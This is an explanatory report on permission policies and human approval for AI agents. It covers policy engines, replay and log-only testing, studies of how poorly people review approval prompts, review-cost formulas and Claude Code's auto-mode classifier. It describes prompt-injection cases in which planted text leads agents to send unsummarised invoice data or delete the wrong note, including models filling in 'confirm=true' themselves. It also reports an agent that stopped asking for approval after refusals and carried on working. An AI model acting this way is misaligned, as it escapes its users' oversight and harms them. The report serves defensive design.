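If a call passes the root policy but not the other two, Trident asks the user to approve it, and the approval covers that exact call once. A user who wants to allow more can request an amendment, which must stay within the root policy and expires when the task ends.

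The developers compared the two systems on a new benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to decide what to do from text that may contain an attack. The ranges cover four models:

| | Progent | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed under attack | 33.9–68.7% | 54.2–74.2% |
| Successful attacks if the user approves everything | 7.0–41.8% | 3.4–4.8% |
| Successful attacks if the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call | 5.8–11.9% | 0% |
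| Requests for approval per attacked task | 1.17–3.29 | 0.91–1.25 |

The advantage is clear on this benchmark, but the developers designed the benchmark for the problem that Trident solves. On AgentDojo, where most tasks are simpler, the two systems completed similar shares of tasks with three of the four models. Trident asks less often partly because it approves a call itself when all the inputs come from trusted sources. With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent.

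The hand-written root policies made less difference than one might expect. *Trident* reports a test that replaced them with generic policies, which allowed every read and required either the task policy or the user to permit each write. The agent completed 52.5% of attacked tasks with the generic policies, compared with 54.2% with the hand-written ones, and requests rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per task. A root policy mainly limits what a careless user can approve, so a company can start with a simple one.

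Fixed rules are enough for the retailer's support agent, which does the same few jobs every day. Policies for each task make more sense for a general office assistant, as long as they stay within fixed limits.

### Automatic checks for faulty rules

Whoever writes a rule, software can find some of its mistakes before the agent makes a single call. AgentCore converts Cedar policies into formulas and searches for rules that can never apply or that permit too much. AWS gives an example of each:

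```
customer_tier == "Gold" && customer_tier == "Platinum"

orderQuantity >= 100 || orderQuantity < 100
```

No customer has both tiers, so a permit with the first condition never allows anything. The condition should use "or" instead of "and". Every order meets the second condition, so a permit with that condition has no limit.

The software can also compare two versions of a policy, which helps with edits that look stricter than they are. In another example, a permit for bulk discounts excludes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule now has an extra condition but allows more, since an order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount. The comparison labels the change "More permissive". Progent applies the same test to its updates, and a company could use it in the same way, by letting one administrator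 tighten a rule but requiring a second to approve any change that loosens one.

When someone adds or edits a rule directly, AgentCore checks it together with all existing rules, as AWS's *Policy create and update* explains. By default it rejects the rule if the analysis finds any problem, but AWS offers a setting that ignores all findings. An administrator who uses that setting to get past one harmless warning also loses the protection against serious problems.

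These checks find contradictions, but they miss consistent rules that don't match what the author wanted. If the retailer types $1,000 instead of $100 as the limit for refunds without approval, the rule is still consistent, and finding the mistake requires testing the rule against real calls.

### Replaying past calls

A company that already runs an agent can test new rules on the record of the agent's past calls to see which calls they would have blocked. Yu and colleagues use this method to find rules that block legitimate work. They look only at conversations in which the agent completed its task, and flag a rule if it would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to one of its tools.

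They found such a rule while developing NOMOS for a telephone company. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler reversed this and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time to send one. The rule passed every automatic check on its structure, but it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also stopped the agent from restoring a customer's line while a bill was overdue. That part was correct and would have refused none of 44 calls, so the right repair was to remove only the payment request tool from the rule.

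No rule in the final airline and retail sets reached 90%. The highest rate was 5 of 6 bookings, mostly because the agent had made a second change without a second confirmation. A person needs to judge such a result, because the rule may be right and the old behaviour wrong.

A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have asked for the missing confirmation and carried on. The method also detects only rules that block too much, so a rule that never blocks anything passes, even if a mistake has disabled it.

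### Log-only runs

The last step before enforcing a rule is to run it on live calls without letting it affect them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how AgentCore does this. The engine tests each log-only rule on every call and records the result, but only the active rules decide whether the call runs. The engine also counts "decision flips", the calls whose outcome the rule would have changed. When satisfied, the administrator can make the rule active with one command and return it to log-only mode with another.

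The count is easy to misread. Suppose the retailer wants to lower the limit for unapproved refunds from $100 to $50. If it adds a log-only permit for refunds under $50, the count stays at zero, because the existing permit already allows those refunds. To count the refunds that the lower limit would stop, the retailer should instead test a forbid on unapproved refunds of $50 or more.

According to AWS, a count that stays at zero means that activating the rule will not block current traffic. The rule may still not work. A forbid aimed at a rare attack should have a count of zero in an ordinary week, but a forbid with the wrong amount also has a count of zero. Sending a few test calls that the rule should stop would distinguish the two.

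AgentCore tests each log-only rule separately against the active ones. If the retailer plans to add a permit for a new tool together with a forbid that limits it, the test of the forbid will show no changed decisions, because the engine still refuses every call to that tool by default.

A second setting with the same name puts the whole engine in log-only mode. This suits a company adding a policy engine to an agent already in use, but the engine enforces no rules, even those marked as active, until someone changes the setting. History-based rules can run in log-only mode too, but adding one presumably still ends every open session, since AWS mentions no exception for log-only rules.

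### How permissions widen in use

Tests show how a rule works when it takes effect. People tend to loosen it afterwards, because a rule that is too strict interrupts their work immediately, while they may see no problem with a permissive one until something goes wrong.

Figures from Anthropic show how far this can go when users write their own rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command at all. Another 43% had rules for an interpreter, a program that runs code, such as this one:

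```
Bash(python:*)
```

The rule allows any command that starts with "python". A user may add it to let the agent run a few tests, but it permits almost anything, because a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger. If all three percentages refer to active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of those who had written a shell rule had in effect allowed the agent to run arbitrary code. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

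Sixty-two percent of users had loosened the controls in other ways, either by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command or by using the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for its auto mode, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. They describe individual programmers, not administrators who set rules for a company, and they don't measure how often a broad rule led to harm. Still, they come from actual settings files, and they show that a permission system that looks strict can restrict very little.

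Auto mode addresses the problem by suspending any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It leaves the settings file unchanged, so the rule applies again when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules would be a more lasting fix, but they are hard to write for a shell. Even a rule that allows only the project's test command lets the agent run arbitrary code if it can edit the test files.

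Part of the trouble is that a rule can outlast its purpose. The programmer needed Python for one afternoon, but the permission never expires. Trident avoids this by limiting each approval to one call and discarding amendments after the task. Progent's policies also start afresh with each task. Because permissions don't accumulate, users of these systems have to approve some things repeatedly.

### Owners, review dates and expiry

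Rules in AgentCore last until someone removes them. A draft generated from plain English disappears after seven days, but AWS calls a policy permanent once it is created. A company using AgentCore therefore has to decide who looks after each rule and for how long.

The retailer could keep a short record for every rule. Two examples:

| | Limit on refunds | Access for a stock count |
|---|---|---|
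| Rule | Forbid refunds over $500 | Permit the agent to edit stock levels |
| Owner | Head of finance | Warehouse manager |
| Reason | A sentence in the refund policy | Annual stock count |
| Next review | 1 March, or when the payment tool changes | None needed |
| Expiry | None | 31 January |
| If everyone forgets about it | The limit stays | The permission ends |

As the last row shows, only the permit can safely expire by itself, so the forbid has a review date instead.

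The owner should understand the work and also have to answer for the harm. If only the support team can change the refund limit, the people setting it will hear every complaint about slow refunds but may never see the losses. NOMOS makes ownership easier by storing the original sentence with each rule. When the finance department rewrites its refund policy, the administrator can find and replace the rules based on the old wording.

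To start a review, the retailer can use Cedar's diagnostics to list the permits that have allowed no calls since the last review, then remove them. Default deny will refuse the calls those permits covered, and anyone who still needs one will say so. Lack of use is not a reason to remove a forbid, because a forbid that has blocked nothing for a year may still be the only rule preventing a disaster.

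A new model does not necessarily require new rules. Yu and colleagues applied their ten airline rules unchanged to an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. Adding a tool, however, requires a review, because the existing forbid rules may not apply to it. Default deny blocks the tool only until someone permits it. If the retailer adds and permits a tool called issue_store_credit, its $500 limit on issue_refund would not stop the agent from giving a customer $5,000 in credit.

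## How well people judge the calls sent to them

An "ask" rule protects the online retailer only if the person who answers can tell a dangerous call from a harmless one. In the largest published test, people approved most of the dangerous calls they saw.

### What a reviewer sees

A coding agent's prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run. The user can approve it once, approve it along with similar future commands, or refuse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a request to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched the file for both words. The user could also choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. That choice would have let the agent make any edit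 of this kind without approval.

A short command can reveal even less. The routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code setup.py contains. "cargo build" compiles a program and also runs scripts from the outside packages the program uses. A malicious script could read the key the user logs in to other machines with, and the prompt would still show only "cargo build".

In other cases the missing information is in the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to fill a file called report.csv with unsummarised rows from the invoices. The agent then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are unremarkable, so a reviewer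 who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The way users handled approvals contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do; a few involved both. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often either problem occurs. The two problems are probably connected, since people who learn nothing from prompts have little reason to keep reading them.

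### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It had hired them through a research company, and they knew the work as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

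The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
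| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore let through 86.4% of the harmful calls. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added little even as a second check.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many permission prompts. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. At that early rate, they would have caught roughly 180 commands overall instead of 143.

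The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and might have checked more carefully if they had been guarding a company's live database. Anthropic does not say how the research company chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly were also more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused, and a reviewer that refused every command would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, as it was when it gave its figures on permission rules. These limits could explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but hardly most of it.

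In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. This does not by itself show that they review the prompts carelessly, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do object when they have something they can read and disagree with. But people often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the 39% does not show that they are good at finding danger in plans.

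### What developers report about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another objected that having to click something every ten seconds removes the speed that makes an agent worth using.

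About three quarters of these developers said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it depends on noticing the unusual request, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do. The two groups did different work, so their figures are not directly comparable, but people probably overstate how careful they are.

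In the interviews, one developer described refusing several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. In most systems a refusal covers only one call, so a reviewer who objects to the aim, such as reading a password file by any means, needs a deny rule that also covers other ways of achieving it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach.

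In a larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (61%) as among the rest (67%). The share who often approved a given kind without close review was lowest for reading passwords and other secrets (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%).

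Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent work and interrupt it when necessary, instead of studying each request.

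Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve, without careful review, four sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Diffs may help by giving people something definite to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. The survey does not show which, and it has other weaknesses. Respondents judged their own behaviour, and approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be reasonable.

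### Yan's comparison of three permission designs

If people judge individual calls badly, letting them decide in advance, away from the pressure of the task, might help. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

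One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already allowed eight of the required actions, and participants decided on the other ten actions, including all the overreach. The third group first wrote four standing rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never" (a deny rule).

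| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions and reported a strong sense of control.

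The rules protected people so little because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions between them:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran did so because a participant approved them at a prompt. Some participants contradicted answers they had given about similar actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, an "ask" prompt came up for something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and the participant approved it in 24 of them.

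Participants had some reason to choose "ask". A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as an unwanted $25 lounge pass. But for private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They could not know in advance what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open probably seemed safer.

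The reason people in this group approved so much more when asked is less clear. The three designs differ in who made the rules, when people decided and which actions reached them, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The approval rates are also not quite comparable, because "never" rules blocked some actions that their authors would have refused if asked. But this cannot explain the whole result, since across all 245 actions, 60.4% of the overreach ran in this group, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the rules were already protecting them, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

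Overreach is also a milder failing than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, especially as no real money was involved. Without the phone call, the approval rates are 32.4% for people who reviewed every action and 60.7% for those with standing rules, so that one harmless example does not explain the gap. More than half of the final standing-rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the original participants alone showed a gap of 25.0 points, larger than the overall gap.

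An "ask" rule blocks a call only if the person asked says no. If the retailer's managers already know that the agent should never open employees' salary records, they should write a deny rule instead of having the agent ask a busy colleague each time.

### Showing the effect of a call

Better prompts can help people judge calls. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first version had only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but stated the combined effect in a sentence or two and linked it to the relevant events. In the invoice example, it read, "The attachment was built from raw invoice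 rows", followed by a sentence about who would receive it.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

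Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the adjusted difference of 7.9 points between the last two screens could be due to chance. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests whether or not the screen stated the effect.

The fuller screens also take longer. At these speeds, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the combined effect. The volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and half of them were harmful. A reviewer who meets one harmful request in a thousand would probably be less alert. The statement of the combined effect also has to be correct, and in a separate test, the software that works out the effects recognised 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues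 did not test whether people notice when the software's statement is wrong.

Another approach is to let a command run and ask the user about what it does. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. It can also stop a command when it tries to open a protected file. The user then decides whether the program may read a particular key, rather than whether "cargo build" may run. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way.

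The agent also faced 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed or overwrote files. After seeing a list of the changes, the agent undid the damage by itself in eight. In the other three, it took the damage for normal behaviour, leaving the user to reject the changes at the end. However, no people took part in these tests, and a program answered the prompts, always choosing to allow. The results show that asking about effects can reduce the number of questions, but not that people answer them better.

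Wu and colleagues also recommend previewing an action's effects, but they list the benefit as a hypothesis and ask whether previews would improve decisions or only raise confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They were checking finished answers to questions, so the results may not apply to approving calls.

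### What to put in the prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers a useful starting list, though it is design advice without tests behind it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colour that indicates whether the action can be undone, and a choice between approving, rejecting and modifying it. The prompt should also make clear that the agent will wait if nobody answers. For the broken kettle, the retailer's prompt might look like this:

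```
Pay $180 to the card that paid for order K-1042?

Order record:       1 kettle, $180, delivered 2 June
Earlier refunds:    none
Customer's message: "The kettle arrived broken."
Can staff undo it?  No, not after payment
If nobody answers:  the refund stays unpaid
```

The order and the earlier refunds should come from the retailer's records, not from the agent, as should the facts that a rule tests. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in the agent's log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed this, but the basket held two.

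The guide also suggests a panel that gives the agent's reasons for acting, but this adds a risk. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's research accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. An agent following a planted instruction can also give a reasonable-sounding explanation. If the panel is included at all, it should come after the facts.

Warnings also need careful design. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, such as a recruitment assistant that followed a hidden note in a candidate's CV. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, although three quarters felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they saw the warnings as a sign of openness.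 The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check. A prompt stating that a refund would go to a card the customer has never used meets both conditions, unlike a banner reading "AI can make mistakes".

### Approving plans

Users reject many more plans than commands, which seems a good reason to have them judge plans instead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent drafted a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix flawed plans and errors in execution, but it also made some plans worse, required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. Their trust still did not match how well the agent had performed, and the researchers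 suspect that plausible plans misled them.

A plan also describes calls the agent has not yet made, so approving it does not stop the agent from making different calls if it later reads a planted instruction. The approval limits the agent only when software turns the plan into rules and checks each call against them, as Sapien does with its permitted sequences. A retailer's manager could then approve "look up the order, refund its price once", and the software would refuse any other call.

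*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that the most common practice is to check only at the end of a task, and proposes confirmations at chosen points during the task instead. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that research preferred these confirmations to a single check at the end, because one early mistake can spoil all the later steps. A check at the end is also too late for calls that cannot be undone.

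### Asking less often

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to show people fewer prompts. Judging by Anthropic's figures, this would help a little, but it would not make people reliable. If they reviewed every command as well as they do near the start of a session, the share of dangerous commands they catch might rise from 5% towards 17%.

Yan's study gives no sign that people become stricter when they see fewer prompts. People who had a model's help answered 10 prompts instead of 18, and seven of the 10 concerned overreach, yet they approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among people who answered every prompt. Both sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, so they cannot show what happens over a working day. The results suggest that people do not automatically use the time saved to read more closely, so that time has to go into better prompts.

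To measure how well its staff review refunds, the retailer could borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally place a false request in the queue, such as a $400 refund on a $40 order, with the payment disabled. The share of these requests that staff approve is their miss rate for that kind of mistake. The tests may also make staff more careful. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, more than 90% of the people who noticed the deception said it had made them more cautious. This doesn't show that they then caught more mistakes, but further false requests would help the retailer find out whether its own staff do.

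## Balancing the review load against unchecked risk

Every call that an "ask" rule holds takes up somebody's time. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the online retailer's rules hold 10,000 calls a day and a member of staff spends 30 seconds on each:

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

Reviewing all 10,000 calls would take more than ten people a full day. If the rules held only 5% of the calls for review, staff would have 500 to judge, which would take about four hours. The other 9,500 would run without review, so the saving is worthwhile only if most of the serious risk lies in the 500.

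### When a review pays

Whether to review a call depends on four quantities: the chance p that the call is harmful, the loss L if a harmful call runs, the reviewer's catch rate c (the share of harmful calls the reviewer refuses), and the cost k of one review, including the delay.

Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the harmful calls that the reviewer misses still run, so the expected cost is p(1 − c)L + k. The review pays when

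p(1 − c)L + k < pL

which simplifies to

p × c × L > k

Suppose that one call in 1,000 is harmful and a review costs 40 cents, with 30 cents for staff time and 10 cents for the delay. The table compares the catch rates of paid testers (13.6%) and Claude Code's classifier (89%) in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

| Loss from a harmful call | Saved per review at 13.6% | Saved per review at 89% | Does a 40-cent review pay? |
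|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 3 cents | 18 cents | At neither rate |
| $1,000 | 14 cents | 89 cents | Only at 89% |
| $5,000 | 68 cents | $4.45 | At both rates |

For losses between about $450 and $2,940, whether a call is worth holding for review depends on how good the reviewer is. A company that assumes its staff catch nearly everything will therefore hold many calls that are not worth holding.

The formula leaves out the cost of refusing legitimate calls. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of the harmless calls, and each mistake costs b, the condition becomes

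p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × b

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused roughly one legitimate request in ten. If each wrong refusal cost the retailer $2, these refusals would add about 20 cents to the average cost of a review.

The chance of harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because serious mistakes are rare and a company may have no record of one. Average losses can also be misleading. A company can absorb a thousand wrong refunds of $40 more easily than the loss of its customer database, so it may reasonably pay for reviews of database deletions even if they fail this test.

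### How extra prompts weaken the others

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. To the extent that the prompts caused the fall, each new prompt makes the reviewer worse at judging the others.

Suppose a reviewer has ten payments to check, each with a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $10 per payment, or $100 in total, so a reviewer who catches 17% of harmful calls saves $17 on average. A manager then adds 50 edits to customer notes, each with an expected loss of 10 cents, which raises the total to $105. If the reviewer now catches an average of 11% of harmful calls, halfway between the two measured rates, the expected savings fall to $11.55.

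The manager has added 25 minutes of work and reduced the protection by about a third. An "ask" rule can therefore do harm even if reviewing each call takes almost no time. It is worth adding only if the harm it prevents outweighs both the added review time and the harm that reviewers will now miss elsewhere.

### Applications that never ask

Many applications have the opposite problem. In their November 2026 study, Yao and colleagues also traced what 41 open-source hosts do by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. Sixteen of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents had no approval step.

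The tool servers seldom make up for this. An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. A server can ask the user a question through the host (MCP calls this elicitation), but many hosts do not relay these questions. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that ask for confirmation by default. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of them refuse to run, 30 run anyway, and the other 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can fill in itself.

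A confirmation value that the model can supply itself offers little protection. In a test with planted instructions, five low-cost models used a tool that required "confirm=true" before deleting a note. When the planted text did not mention this value, the models still supplied it and deleted the wrong note in 127 of 169 attempts.

Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairings, nothing enforced a person's approval. They calculated how this would change under three other defaults:

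| Default | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that refuse to run | Non-destructive tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Hosts ask unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

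Asking about every tool without a safe label nearly closes the gap but requires many prompts. The last column covers only tools that the researchers' search program flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, so it does not describe harmless tools in general. All the figures count pairings of tools and applications, not actual calls. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% figure to 47.5%.

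The study measured whether a person gets to decide, but it did not measure how well that person decides. The stricter default would add an approval step to 55.3% of the pairings. If every pairing were equally likely to produce a harmful call, the added step would stop only about 7.5% of all harmful calls with reviewers who catch 13.6% of the ones they see, and about 49% with reviewers who catch 89%. The stricter default suits an application that makes a few calls an hour, but one that makes thousands needs to sort them before review.

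### Risk tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting an agent's actions by their impact and by whether someone can undo them. The examples here apply its tiers to the retailer:

| Tier | Kind of action | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The call runs | Look up an order |
| Notify | Medium risk | The call runs and an operator is told | Change a delivery note |
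| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The call waits for a person | Pay a $180 refund |

The "notify" tier avoids the wait, but the operator can only fix mistakes afterwards. It therefore suits changes that staff can reverse before they affect anyone. Notifications can pile up unread, so the retailer might send a daily summary instead of a message for each edit.

AWS's separate security guidance is stricter. It lets only reads run without approval and requires one reviewer even for a low-risk write. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. A company that followed this literally would need a person to review every edited note. Under the review-cost model, the "notify" tier suits such edits better because so little could be lost.

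Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two people each caught 13.6% of harmful calls independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

at twice the cost. The real figure would probably be lower, since two people who see the same uninformative prompt are likely to make the same mistake.

AWS also advises against treating a language model's choice of tier for a call as final. Planted text could cause the model to rate a dangerous call as low-risk, and the call would then run before anyone saw it. A model can suggest a tier, but ordinary code should check the suggestion. For the retailer, the amount and the tool's name would put a refund in the "approve" tier, regardless of the customer's message.

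AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar policies, but other software has to send the notifications and wait for the approvals. AWS also recommends an automatic filter that keeps calls that clearly break a policy out of the review queue, so that people review the doubtful cases.

### What happens when nobody answers

A held call can wait only so long. AWS describes how to handle the wait with Step Functions, its service for running multi-step processes:

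1. The process creates a token, a code that identifies this request, and pauses.
2. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer.
3. The application returns the token with the reviewer's answer, and the process continues.
4. If no answer arrives in time, the process escalates the request or applies a safe default, normally a refusal.

Waiting for a reviewer can itself cause a failure. In AgentCore, the agent has to keep answering regular health checks while it waits. If the waiting code blocks those answers, AgentCore ends the session after 15 minutes.

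A longer time limit cannot fix a shortage of reviewers. One person who spends 30 seconds on each call can review 120 an hour. If 150 arrive every hour, the backlog grows until about 30 an hour expire unanswered, whatever the limit. If the default for expired calls is "deny", the retailer refuses a fifth of its held calls without looking at them. If it is "allow", a fifth run unreviewed, and an attacker could raise that share by flooding the queue with harmless requests.

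AWS recommends monitoring the length of the review queue. If it keeps growing, a company can add reviewers, move low-risk calls to another tier, or slow the agent down. AWS also accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each covers one specific command, form of argument or resource and can be revoked. It rules out approvals that cover every future call of a given type, which would bring back the problem of allow rules that widen over time.

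### An automated reviewer as another branch

The retailer could also have a model review calls that no fixed rule decides. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic made it the default in August 2026 for individual and team plans, and has since extended it to other customers. With some exceptions, such as edits to protected settings files, Anthropic's documentation gives this order of checks:

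```
if      a deny rule matches                       then deny
else if an ask rule matches                       then ask
else if a narrow allow rule matches               then allow
else if the call reads or edits project files     then allow
else if the classifier judges it safe             then allow
else                                                   deny
```

The fixed rules run before the classifier, so it cannot approve anything that a deny rule forbids. It also never reviews a call that an earlier branch allows.

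Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons only about the calls that the first flagged. In tests from March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task.

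The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore cannot affect whether a call is approved, and text planted in a web page does not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also cannot determine where the agent got a job number or a file name.

Inside the classifier, Anthropic ranks four kinds of instruction:

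1. Hard denials always block. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems.
2. Soft denials block destructive actions unless an exception or the user's explicit request clears them.
3. Exceptions allow routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise block.
4. An explicit request from the user clears any remaining soft denial, provided it describes the exact action.

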